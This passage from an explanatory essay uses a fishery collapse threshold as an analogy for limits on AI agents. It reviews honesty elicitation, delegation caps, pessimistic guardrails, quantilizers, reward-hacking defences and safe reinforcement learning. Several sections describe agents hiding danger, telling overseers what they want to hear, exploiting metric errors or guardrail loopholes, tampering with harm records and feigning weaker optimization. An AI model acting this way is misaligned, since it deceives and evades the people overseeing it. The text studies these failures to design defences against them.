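However, the agent has a reason not to report danger. If it estimates the threshold at 60, an honest report reduces its catch by 6.84 units. If it reports nothing, it can legally fish down to 56.45, although it believes this has a 96% chance of causing a collapse. A fleet that can easily move to another stock might do that. The rule-maker then gets no benefit from the agent's knowledge, and the overall risk is 5%, as it was under the fixed floor.

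Paying the fleet for the catch it gives up would remove this incentive but create another, since any fleet could claim a high threshold to collect the payment. A fine for causing a collapse works better in theory. Here, a fine of more than 7.5 units would make honesty more profitable, because an honest fleet's risk of being fined is 5% instead of 96%. But a collapse can take years to show, and by then the fleet may no longer exist.

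### Getting an honest estimate

A rule-maker may not be able to tell what an AI agent knows, even if nobody has given the agent a reason to lie. If developers reward a model for answers that look right to them, it may learn to give the rule-maker's own estimate of 40 when its internal calculations point to 60. Alignment researchers call the problem of getting a model to report what it believes *eliciting latent knowledge*.

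*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes training a model only to predict, and never rewarding it for the consequences of its predictions. This "Scientist AI" would learn from data that label most human statements as claims. For example, it would learn that a minister said the stock was safe, not that the stock was safe. To explain such statements, the model would have to estimate whether the stock really is safe, and a user could then ask for that estimate. The paper sets out requirements for this labelling but no finished method.

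The model could answer a question directly or by averaging over possible explanations z. The two answers should agree, by the law of total probability:

P(X) = Σ P(z) × P(X | z)

Suppose a model assigns a 30% probability to warmer water harming young cod. It also assigns a 40% probability to the threshold being above 56.45 if the water is harming them, and 2% if it isn't. Together, these imply an overall probability of 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.02, or 13.4%, that the threshold is above 56.45. If the model's direct estimate is 3%, its estimates are inconsistent, and the rule-maker shouldn't rely on the 3%. *Latent Coherence* (2026) examines whether current language models pass this kind of test without special training. It notes that earlier work found them breaking simpler rules, such as that the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 1.

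But a consistent model isn't necessarily honest, since it could give the false 3% and adjust its other answers to match. Bengio and colleagues argue that such a coordinated lie is unlikely unless something in training rewards it. They concede that the elicitation problem isn't fully solved, because a model might hold beliefs that it can't put into words, and these would never appear in its explanations.

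### Limited discretion

Economists have studied a related problem since Bengt Holmström's work on delegation in the 1970s. In this problem, a principal has to leave a decision to a better-informed agent with somewhat different interests. The principal can't pay the agent for good decisions and can only limit which decisions the agent may take.

Let s be the best catch for everyone, which only the agent knows. On a scale from 0 to 1, the rule-maker considers every value of s equally likely. The agent would prefer to take s + b, where b is its bias, and the rule-maker's loss is the squared difference between the actual catch and s. If the rule-maker allows any catch up to a cap c, the agent takes s + b when it can and c otherwise. The average loss is

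b² × (c − b) + [(1 − c)³ + b³] / 3

The first term comes from cases where the agent gets what it wants and takes b too much. The second comes from cases where the cap stops it. The derivative with respect to c is b² − (1 − c)², and setting it to zero gives

c = 1 − b

This holds for a bias of up to 1/2. With a larger bias, the rule-maker does best to allow no choice and set the catch at 1/2. Melumad and Shibano solved this case in 1991, and Alonso and Matouschek later found more general conditions under which a simple cap is the best rule.

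For the stock of 100 units, suppose the best catch is between 20 and 60 units, and the agent wants to catch 8 units more than is best. The bias is 8/40, or 0.2, so the cap is 52 units, which means a floor of 48 units on the remaining stock. The typical (root-mean-square) error in the catch is then 6.9 units. It would be 8 without a cap, and 11.5 if the rule-maker set every catch at 40.

A rule-maker who is more uncertain about the best catch can be right to give a better-informed agent more discretion. If the rule-maker could narrow the best catch to between 35 and 45, a bias of 8 would be too large and the agent should get no choice. When the range is 40 units wide, the benefit of the agent's knowledge outweighs the harm from its bias. More discretion also makes sense when the agent's interests are closer to everyone else's.

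The fleet in the earlier sections gains from every unit it catches, so it would always fish up to the cap. Under the theory, the best limit for such an agent is one that doesn't depend on what the agent knows, like the fixed floor. Discretion suits a fleet that depends on this one stock and so would itself lose a lot from overfishing.

The squared loss is also a poor description of a collapse, because it treats taking a unit too many as no worse than taking a unit too few. If taking too much costs k times as much as taking too little, the same calculation gives

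c = 1 − b × √k

With k = 4, the cap falls from 52 to 44 units. With k = 16, discretion disappears and every fleet gets 28 units.

A cap doesn't require the agent to report anything, but the rule-maker has to know roughly how large the bias is. The output floor for banks is a similar limit.

### Planning for the worst plausible model

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent designed to be cautious. It ranks its models of the world by probability and keeps the most probable ones until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β. It then chooses the plan with the best worst-case result among those models.

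Suppose the agent has five models of the fish stock:

| Threshold in the model | Probability | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40% | 40% |
| 50 | 25% | 65% |
| 30 | 20% | 85% |
| 60 | 12% | 97% |
| 70 | 3% | 100% |

With β = 0.95 the agent keeps the first four models and, if a collapse is bad enough, stops just above 60. With β = 0.98 it keeps all five and stops just above 70.

This alone doesn't stop a better-informed agent from using up the margin, because models with high thresholds drop out of the 95% set as the agent learns. If its belief is a normal distribution centred on 40, the set extends to 1.96 standard errors above 40. An agent with a standard error of 10 stops at 59.6, but one with a standard error of 2 stops at 43.9, almost as low as under the own-belief rule.

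Cohen and Hutter's safety theorem offers more. Take any event E that has never happened and that a reasonably simple program could recognize. For the true model of the world, there is a pessimistic twin that is identical until E happens and then gives zero reward forever. Nothing the agent observes before E can tell the two apart, so the twin never loses probability relative to the true model. If β is close enough to 1, the twin stays in the set, and by the worst-case calculation the agent gains nothing from causing E. It does something else or lets a human mentor decide. The probability that the agent itself is ever the first to cause E is at most

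(1 − β) / (c × w)

where w is the initial probability of the true model and c is the initial probability of the twin divided by w.

If a stock has never fallen below 50, no amount of data from higher levels can rule out a collapse just below 50. A sufficiently pessimistic agent therefore won't take the stock below 50, however much it learns, unless its mentor does so first. By contrast, the agent in Décamps and colleagues' model sometimes wants to search for the threshold as fast as possible.

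The required pessimism can be extreme. In an example with invented numbers, if w is 1% and c is 10%, keeping the risk at 5% requires a β of 0.99995, so the agent has to plan for a great many far-fetched models. If letting the mentor act alone for a while raises w to 50%, a β of 0.9975 is enough. Cohen and Hutter also prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor and asks for help less and less often. But the true world has to be among the agent's models, and Cohen and Hutter have no practical algorithm for complicated environments.

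A *guardrail*, a separate check that blocks dangerous actions, can also be pessimistic. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, compare such a guardrail to a committee whose members each hold a different theory. A theory is represented on the committee if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all more probable theories. If α is below δ times the initial probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true risk never exceeds the highest risk that any member predicts.

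If the five fish models were equally likely at first, α has to be below 0.05 × 0.2, or 0.01, for a δ of 5%. The model with a threshold of 70 has a share of 0.03, which is above that limit, so the guardrail blocks any catch that would take the stock down to 70. An average over all five models would show only a 3% risk of collapse at 61.

The researchers tested such guardrails on a simulated slot machine with ten arms that explodes if a payout is too high. With a small α, the guardrail blocked almost every action. With α near 1, it rarely blocked anything and the machine often exploded. At values in between, it did about as well as averaging the theories' predictions.

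Bengio and colleagues also consider an agent that interferes with the record of harm. As long as the survey works, no data can distinguish the theory that harm means a collapse from the theory that harm means a *recorded* collapse, so a cautious committee keeps both. If tampering counts as a harm under the first theory, the guardrail can block the agent's first attempt to tamper.

They leave open how to prevent the agent from finding loopholes in the guardrail's risk estimates. This is the same problem as with the 100 stocks. If the guardrail wrongly passes 1% of dangerous plans, an agent with 100 such plans has a 63% chance of having at least one that passes, and it can choose that plan if it knows which ones will pass.

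The later Scientist AI design also includes a guardrail, which withholds an answer if giving it would raise the predicted risk of harm too much. Its developers prove that the probability of training a dangerous predictor is at most C × R, where R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of accuracy before training, and C is the largest factor by which training can increase that share. They argue that both numbers are small but haven't measured them. The proof doesn't cover honest mistakes. If all the data came from large fish stocks, as in the simulated fishery of Boettiger and colleagues, an honest predictor might fail to detect the collapse threshold and let the fleet keep fishing.

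Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, apply pessimism to the score instead of the world. They assume that the score has a known correlation r with the true goal when an agent behaves like some reference, such as past fleets. They then prepare for the worst goal consistent with that correlation. The improvement over the reference, in standard deviations, is at least

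r × p − √(1 − r²) × √(D − p²)

where p is the improvement in the score and D measures how far the new behaviour departs from the reference. With r = 0.8 and p = 0.5, the guaranteed improvement is 0.10 if D is 0.5, but −0.12 if D is 1. So the same score is good news if the agent earned it in a familiar way and may be bad news otherwise. The guarantee doesn't cover an agent that does anything the reference never does. If no past fleet took a stock below 60, the correlation contains no information about smaller stocks.

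*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) describes an agent that gives less weight to a reward where its own models or its human raters disagree. Singha reports up to 93.6% less reward hacking in simulations with synthetic raters. The method assumes that disagreement is high wherever the reward is badly wrong, an assumption that fails if all the models share a mistake.

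### Choosing at random among the better options

An agent that doesn't look for the highest-scoring option is less likely to find the metric's worst error. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2015) introduces Jessica Taylor's *quantilizer*, which works this way. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution of actions, such as those people would usually take, ranks the actions by expected score, and chooses at random from the top fraction q.

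The quantilizer never takes any action more than 1/q times as often as the base distribution does, as Carey (2019) explains in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* It keeps a share q of the original probability and scales it up to 1. Therefore

risk of collapse ≤ (risk when choosing from the base distribution) / q

If a random choice causes a collapse 5% of the time, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 may cause one up to 50% of the time. It reaches this limit in the example with 100 stocks, because ranking the stocks by permitted catch puts the most overstated ones first, and about five of the top ten collapse when fished down to the floor. The quantilizer's risk is lower than the 99.4% risk for an agent that always picks the most overstated stock, but much higher than the 5% risk of choosing at random.

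This bound holds however much the agent knows, because knowledge changes only the ranking. It also works well with a larger margin. To keep the risk at 5% with q = 0.1, the rule-maker needs a tolerance of 0.5% per stock, which gives a margin of 25.8. If the agent were free to choose any stock, the margin would have to be 32.9.

The bound weakens quickly when decisions repeat. Over ten separate choices with q = 0.1, a particular sequence of actions can become up to ten billion times as likely as under the base distribution. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers do poorly in repeated games. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions, assuming that the harms from different steps are independent. That assumption doesn't fit a fish stock, where five slightly excessive catches can together cause a collapse that none would have caused alone.

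Carey also shows that the guarantee depends on what the score leaves out. It holds if there is a limit to how *good* the omitted part can be, which is true if the score simply ignores the cost of a collapse. If the omitted part can be arbitrarily good, there are better strategies than quantilizing.

In tests on two simulated control tasks and a pinball video game, agents that maximized a flawed score did badly on the real goal. Quantilizers did better on all three tasks, but clearly beat plain imitation of human players on only one, a hopping robot. According to the theory, they should have done best at pinball, the only task where the guarantee applied.

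*Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* suggests choosing q from a bound on the score's average error, so that a more reliable score permits stronger optimization. It acknowledges that a deceptive system could pretend to optimize less than it does. A reply in a newsletter from the research group Forethought describes how to train a quantilizer as an open problem.

### A second measurement

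If the metric is the weak point, the rule-maker can measure the stock another way. Suppose a second survey also has a standard error of 10, its errors are independent of the first survey's, and the agent must stop as soon as either reading reaches 56.45. A randomly chosen stock now collapses only if both surveys overstate it by more than 16.45, which has a probability of 0.05², or 0.25%. Using the lower reading reduces the catch by about 5.6 units on average.

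An agent that knows the errors of both surveys can still look for a stock that both overstate. Among 100 stocks, there is a 22% chance that at least one such stock exists, which is much less than 99.4% but more than four times the tolerance.

Averaging the two readings would be a mistake here because it would make the metric more accurate without making it harder to exploit. The average has a standard error of 7.07, so the rule-maker might reduce the margin to 11.6. But the chance that at least one of the 100 averages is too high by more than 11.6 is still 99.4%.

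The rule-maker gets more from the second survey by hiding its errors from the agent. The agent chooses a stock first. The rule-maker then surveys that stock again and uses only the new survey to determine when fishing stops. If the agent can't predict the new errors, its choice is independent of them, so the risk returns to 5% with the ordinary margin of 16.45. The rule-maker also has to survey only one stock a second time.

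This depends heavily on the errors being independent. If the two surveys' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the stock that the first survey overstates most has about a 33% chance of collapsing under the second. Two trawl surveys of the same waters would share many errors, because both would miss the fish in the same bay. A survey that counts fish by sound might find them. At Byron, a second meter of the same brand revealed the problem, but only because it was on a different pipe with different noise.

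Tests that an AI agent has never seen, like the hidden tests in SpecBench, can serve the same purpose. They stop being independent if developers repeatedly use the results to improve the agent, because it may then learn to pass those tests too.

### Honest agents and accurate metrics

An agent can't defeat the larger margin, the cap on discretion or the unpredictable second survey by lying, because none of them uses its reports. The raise-only rule matches the fixed floor even if the agent lies, but improves on it only if the agent is honest. Pessimism and quantilization have to be part of the agent's design, so an agent that only appears to be pessimistic or to choose at random provides none of their protection.

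| Design | Needs an honest agent? | Needs an accurate metric? |
|---|---|---|
| Margin for every option | No | No, if the rule-maker knows the size of the errors and the number of options |
| Floor that the agent can only raise | Only to do better than the fixed floor | Yes |
| Cap on discretion | No, but the rule-maker must know its bias | Yes |
| Pessimistic agent or guardrail | Yes, in the sense that it must work as designed | Partly, since it can allow for errors its models include |
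| Quantilizer | Yes, in the same sense | No, but choosing from the base distribution must already be very safe |
| Second survey after the agent has chosen | No | No, if the agent can't predict the new errors |

A rule-maker can combine a raise-only floor, which deals with an uncertain threshold, with a second survey, which deals with a faulty metric. If the agent lies about the threshold, the rule-maker can still use the second survey to enforce the original floor. But neither measure helps if the rule-maker's σ is too small and the agent says nothing.

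## What conservative limits cost in capability

A margin protects a system by leaving part of it unused. For a fleet, that means a smaller catch. For an AI system, it could mean useful tasks that the system has to refuse or hand back to a person. If the threshold of the 100-unit stock is exactly 40, a fleet that knew this could draw 60 units, and every more cautious limit permits less:

| Limit | Usable stock | Given up |
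|---|---|---|
| Perfect knowledge of the threshold | 60 | 0 |
| Informed agent's own-belief rule | 56.7 | 3.3 |
| Ordinary floor | 43.55 | 16.45 |
| Floor that covers 100 options | 27.1 | 32.9 |

The ordinary floor puts 27% of the usable stock off limits. The floor that covers 100 options puts 55% off limits, but it also protects against an agent that seeks out the largest measurement error.

### Better measurement

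With a normal error and an estimated threshold of 40, the usable stock is

60 − z × σ

where z is 1.645 for a tolerance of 5%, 2.326 for 1% and 3.090 for 0.1%.

| Rule-maker's σ | 5% tolerance | 1% tolerance | 0.1% tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56.7 | 55.3 | 53.8 |
| 5 | 51.8 | 48.4 | 44.5 |
| 10 | 43.6 | 36.7 | 29.1 |
| 20 | 27.1 | 13.5 | None |

A rule-maker who changes only the tolerance has to trade catch for safety. Only better measurement can improve both. If σ falls from 10 to 5, the rule-maker can cut the risk from 5% to 0.1% and still allow one more unit of catch.

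A new estimate may come out above 40 and reduce the fleet's catch, but on average the catch rises. Each further study adds less. If each independent study has a standard error of 10, it takes four studies to reach a σ of 5 and 25 to reach 2. At a 5% tolerance, the first three extra studies add 8.2 units of catch and the next 21 add 4.9. The studies help only if their data contain information about the threshold, and data from large, healthy stocks may not.

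### Learning without breaking a limit

An agent new to a task also has to find out which actions work, and caution slows this down. Safe reinforcement learning is the study of how agents can learn while keeping some cost below a limit.

Suppose a fishing boat may net at most 10 sharks per trip on average. The crew knows a method that nets 8. A new method might catch more of the fish they want, but it might also net as many as 14 sharks. The crew can still try it if they choose the method for each trip by lottery. They have to use the old method on at least this share of trips:

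(14 − 10) / (14 − 8) = 2/3

If the old method nets 9.5 sharks instead of 8, the crew can try the new method on only one trip in nine instead of one in three. They therefore learn more slowly and spend most of their time on the old method, which may be poor.

The *Slater margin*, ρ, is the gap between the limit and the cost of the safest available policy. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. If the safest method catches 2 sharks, ρ is 8, even if the crew hasn't discovered that method yet. The margin of the method they already know is d, which is 2 in the first example. *Regret* is the total reward an agent loses while learning, compared with always using the best permitted policy.

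Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, describe an algorithm that stays within the limit in every episode, with high probability. Leaving out constants and logarithms, its regret over T episodes is at most

√T/ρ + 1/(d × ρ)

The algorithm first looks for a safer starting policy. It stops once the pessimistic estimate of a policy's margin is at least half the optimistic estimate of the largest possible margin. It then uses this policy as its fallback while it learns to earn more reward.

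With T = 10,000, d = 0.01 and ρ = 0.1, the formula gives a bound of 2,000. An agent that kept its original fallback would have a bound of about √T/d, or 10,000, equivalent to losing one unit in every episode. If ρ were 0.05, the bound of 2,000 would double to 4,000. These figures show only how the bound changes, because the constants could be large. Zuo and Stradi also prove that no algorithm with the same safety guarantee can do much better in general, so when the Slater margin is small, even a very clever agent loses a lot while learning.

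The agent is assumed to start with a policy it knows to be strictly within the limit, and with upper bounds on that policy's costs. The rewards may change arbitrarily, but the environment and the average costs must stay the same.

*Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar guarantee for agents with several goals, such as catching more fish and burning less fuel. If the agent knows a strictly safe policy and its costs, every policy it tries stays within the limits, with high probability. If it knows the policy but not the costs, it can measure them by repeating the policy, still without a violation. If it knows neither, the guarantee is only that the total violation stays below a constant, which still allows violations, and a single one can cause a collapse.

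The main term in their bound on lost performance grows with the inverse square of the safe policy's margin. Halving the margin makes this term four times as large, and the agent would need 16 times as many episodes to offset the increase. Since this is an upper bound, real agents may be less sensitive to the margin. For their own problem, Zuo and Stradi removed the square from a similar term just by analysing an existing algorithm more closely.

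### A margin that shrinks

An agent could also start with a large margin and reduce it as it learns. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (Zuo, Wang and He, 2026) assumes that a strictly safe policy exists. The agent needs to know the size of the Slater margin, but not the policy itself.

The reward lost to a safety margin depends on how safe the safest available option is. Suppose the best fishing method nets exactly 10 sharks per trip, and the crew wants to average 9 as a safety margin. If the safest method nets 2, they have to use it on one trip in eight. If it nets 8, they have to use it on half their trips. The reward they lose is therefore proportional to the safety margin (1 shark) divided by the Slater margin (8 sharks in the first case and 2 in the second).

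Apart from a logarithmic factor, the margin shrinks as t^(−1/6), where t is the episode number, so it is still half its original size at episode 64 and a tenth at episode one million. The total violation, in which safe episodes can't offset unsafe ones, stays nearly constant. In exchange, regret over T episodes grows as T^(5/6), which is 100,000 for a million episodes. With some other methods, regret grows only as √T, which is 1,000 for a million episodes, but violations grow as √T too.

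In their experiments, Zuo and colleagues used a margin 100,000 times smaller than the theory required, because the theoretical one was too conservative. The test problems were small, with 20 states each, but violations still stayed near zero. A guarantee can thus require a much larger margin than safety in practice does, though nobody can be sure beforehand that a smaller margin will be enough.

None of these guarantees fits a collapse threshold well, because they limit the *expected* cost of an episode and each episode starts afresh. A crew that nets 14 sharks on one trip and 8 on each of two others has met an average limit of 10, but a fleet that crosses a collapse threshold one year can't make up for it by fishing less the next.

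### Reward at different levels of caution

Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, trained simulated robots to complete tasks while avoiding obstacles. One method, PPO-Lag, had access to the true costs, while the other three inferred them from feedback about which attempts were safer or safe enough. All four had the same limits, but their levels of caution, averaged over five runs, differed widely.

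| Method | Goal task: cost (limit 20) | Goal task: reward | Button task: cost (limit 40) | Button task: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLSF, which probably overestimates risk | 8.20 | 5.78 | 4.26 | −2.01 |
| PbCRL, which allows for rare large costs | 18.50 | 23.41 | 37.51 | 8.73 |
| PPO-Lag, which uses the true costs | 20.70 | 23.50 | 38.25 | 8.96 |
| PPO-BT, which underestimates risk | 26.97 | 24.26 | 50.78 | 9.01 |

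In the Goal task, the robot that kept its safety cost to 18.50 earned 4% less reward than the one that far exceeded the limit. The robot with a cost of 8.20 earned 75% less than the robot at 18.50. In the Button task, the most cautious robot earned a negative reward. The methods differ in more than their caution, so these results don't isolate its effect on reward, but they suggest that the first reductions in safety cost sacrifice little reward and later ones sacrifice much more.

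The researchers also lowered the limit for PPO-BT by hand. This reduced its costs, but they report that it balanced reward and safety less well than PbCRL, which estimated the costs more accurately. PbCRL is their own method, but the result agrees with the fish stock calculation, where better measurement was worth more than a larger margin.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, measured how much capability a language model loses under a conservative limit. They trained the model to be more helpful while keeping its harmlessness above a limit at every step. Their method adds the logarithm of the remaining margin to the objective, which penalizes the model more steeply as the margin approaches zero. It also restricts each update to using up at most half the margin. The model must start safely within the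 limit.

Helpfulness rose from 2.39 to 2.74, and Chen and colleagues estimated that no version of the model broke the limit during training. A competing method reached 2.94, but 43.5% of its versions broke the limit. The versions that stayed within it averaged 2.86. Staying within the limit therefore gave up between about a quarter and just over a third of the competing method's improvement. The researchers adjusted only eight parameters and used simulated judges, so the loss for a full-scale system could be quite different.

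### When caution defeats itself

A limit can be so strict that it permits nothing useful. With a σ of 20 and a tolerance of 0.1%, the floor for the fish stock would be 101.8, which is more than the full stock. If the safest fishing method catches 8 sharks and the limit is 10, a margin of more than 2 rules out every method. An agent that has to act anyway then has no guidance about which forbidden option is least dangerous.

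People are also tempted to override strict limits, as governments did when they set cod quotas above the scientific advice. Suppose the rule-maker raises the floor from 56.45 to 72.9, which cuts the risk from 5% to 0.05%. But politicians sometimes suspend the stricter floor, and the fleet then fishes down to 50, where the risk is 16%. If they suspend it more than about 31% of the time, the stock would have been safer under the lower floor, provided everyone obeyed it.

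Adding caution everywhere can fail even when nobody overrides it. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, found that learning agents tend to underestimate costs, for much the same reason as the optimizer's curse. They tested two remedies on simulated robots. Adding a fixed amount to every cost estimate reduced performance, and adding 5 led to more violations than adding 3. Adding a cost only near states that had already proved unsafe led to better performance and fewer violations than adding a fixed amount everywhere.

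Caution can also target the wrong quantity. Managers often try to keep exploited ecosystems steady from year to year. Carpenter and colleagues (2015), in *Allowing variance may enlarge the safe operating space for exploited ecosystems*, modelled a polluted lake, a harvested wild population and a grazed rangeland. In the models, suppressing short-term variation shifted it into slower swings and shrank the range of conditions in which the system was safe.

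This is a reason not to assume that a steady system is safe. The limit on yearly quota changes for Barents Sea cod, for example, steadied the catches but not the stock. The argument doesn't apply to floors, which limit how far a stock may fall rather than how much it may vary.

### The dispute over precaution

Environmental policymakers have long debated whether to accept the drawbacks of strict limits. Under the version of the *precautionary principle* that governments adopted in Rio de Janeiro in 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage.

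The case for a conservative limit is that the fleet can leave 16.45 units in the water and catch them later if the threshold turns out to be low enough, but it can't put them back if it takes them now and the stock collapses. If a study will settle where the threshold is within a year and money earns 5% interest, waiting reduces the value of the catch by less than one unit.

In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that a strong version of the precautionary principle forbids every course of action, including precaution. Delaying a new drug protects some patients from side effects, but others may die without it. Restricting nuclear power can mean burning more coal. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give clear advice only because people notice some risks and overlook others.

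Defenders of precaution can reply that the Rio version isn't that strong, since it asks for cost-effective measures. They can add that cost-benefit analysis requires probabilities, which may not exist for a threshold nobody has crossed, and that small yearly risks of ruin add up.

Sunstein's side answers the asymmetry by pointing out that forgone benefits can be just as irreversible. Approving a drug later doesn't help the patients who died waiting for it. But he accepts a narrower principle for catastrophes, under which regulators may take special precautions when the worst outcome is terrible and nobody can assign it a probability, as long as they also consider the downsides of those precautions.

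For the fish stock, much of the disagreement then comes down to how much catch the fleet gives up for each collapse the rule-maker prevents. With a σ of 10, going from a tolerance of 5% to 1% costs 6.8 units and prevents four collapses in 100 cases. That is 170 units per collapse. The price depends on the shape of the error:

| Change in tolerance | Units given up per collapse prevented, normal error | Same, heavy-tailed Student's t error |
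|---|---|---|
| From 5% to 1% | 170 | 320 |
| From 1% to 0.1% | 850 | 3,600 |

If a collapse loses 1,000 units, a tolerance of 1% is better than 5% whether errors are normal or heavy-tailed, but lowering it further to 0.1% is worthwhile only if they are normal. If a collapse loses 10,000 units, 0.1% is the best choice in both cases. Moderate caution is therefore easy to defend here, while the case for extreme caution depends on how bad a collapse would be.

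### Competition between developers

So far the cost of caution has been lost output. A developer with competitors may also lose its customers. Suppose two AI developers share a market worth 100. If their limits are equally strict, they get 50 each. If only one has loose limits, its system can do more and it gets 80. A strict developer has a 1% chance of causing a disaster and a loose one has a 5% chance, and a disaster costs each of them 200, whoever causes it. The expected results for one developer, using these invented numbers, are:

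| | Rival is strict | Rival is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Strict limits | 46.0 | 8.1 |
| Loose limits | 68.1 | 30.5 |

Loose limits give each developer a higher payoff whatever its rival does, so both choose them and get 30.5 each, instead of the 46 each would get if both chose strict limits. A developer with no rival would choose strict limits if its sales were the same either way.

The result depends on how much of the harm the developers bear, and competition is most dangerous when most of it falls on other people. If each developer lost 1,000 instead of 200 in a disaster, strict limits would be the better choice for each, whatever the rival did.

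One cautious developer still lowers the total risk in this example, from about 10% to 6%, but it loses most of its market. If the risk from the rival with the looser limit grew with its market share, that reduction could disappear. A limit that binds both developers avoids this problem, but each would still gain by secretly loosening its own limit, so someone has to check that both comply.

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman studied a similar race, in which teams can go faster by skimping on safety. The danger can increase with more teams, more hostility between them and, more surprisingly, better information about one another's capabilities.

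Better knowledge of the threshold would reduce the capability lost to caution, since a developer could do more at the same risk. But a developer with competitors has a reason to keep that knowledge to itself. If it did, its rivals and the rule-maker would still be using the old σ, and the developer would become the better-informed agent that the floor has to withstand.
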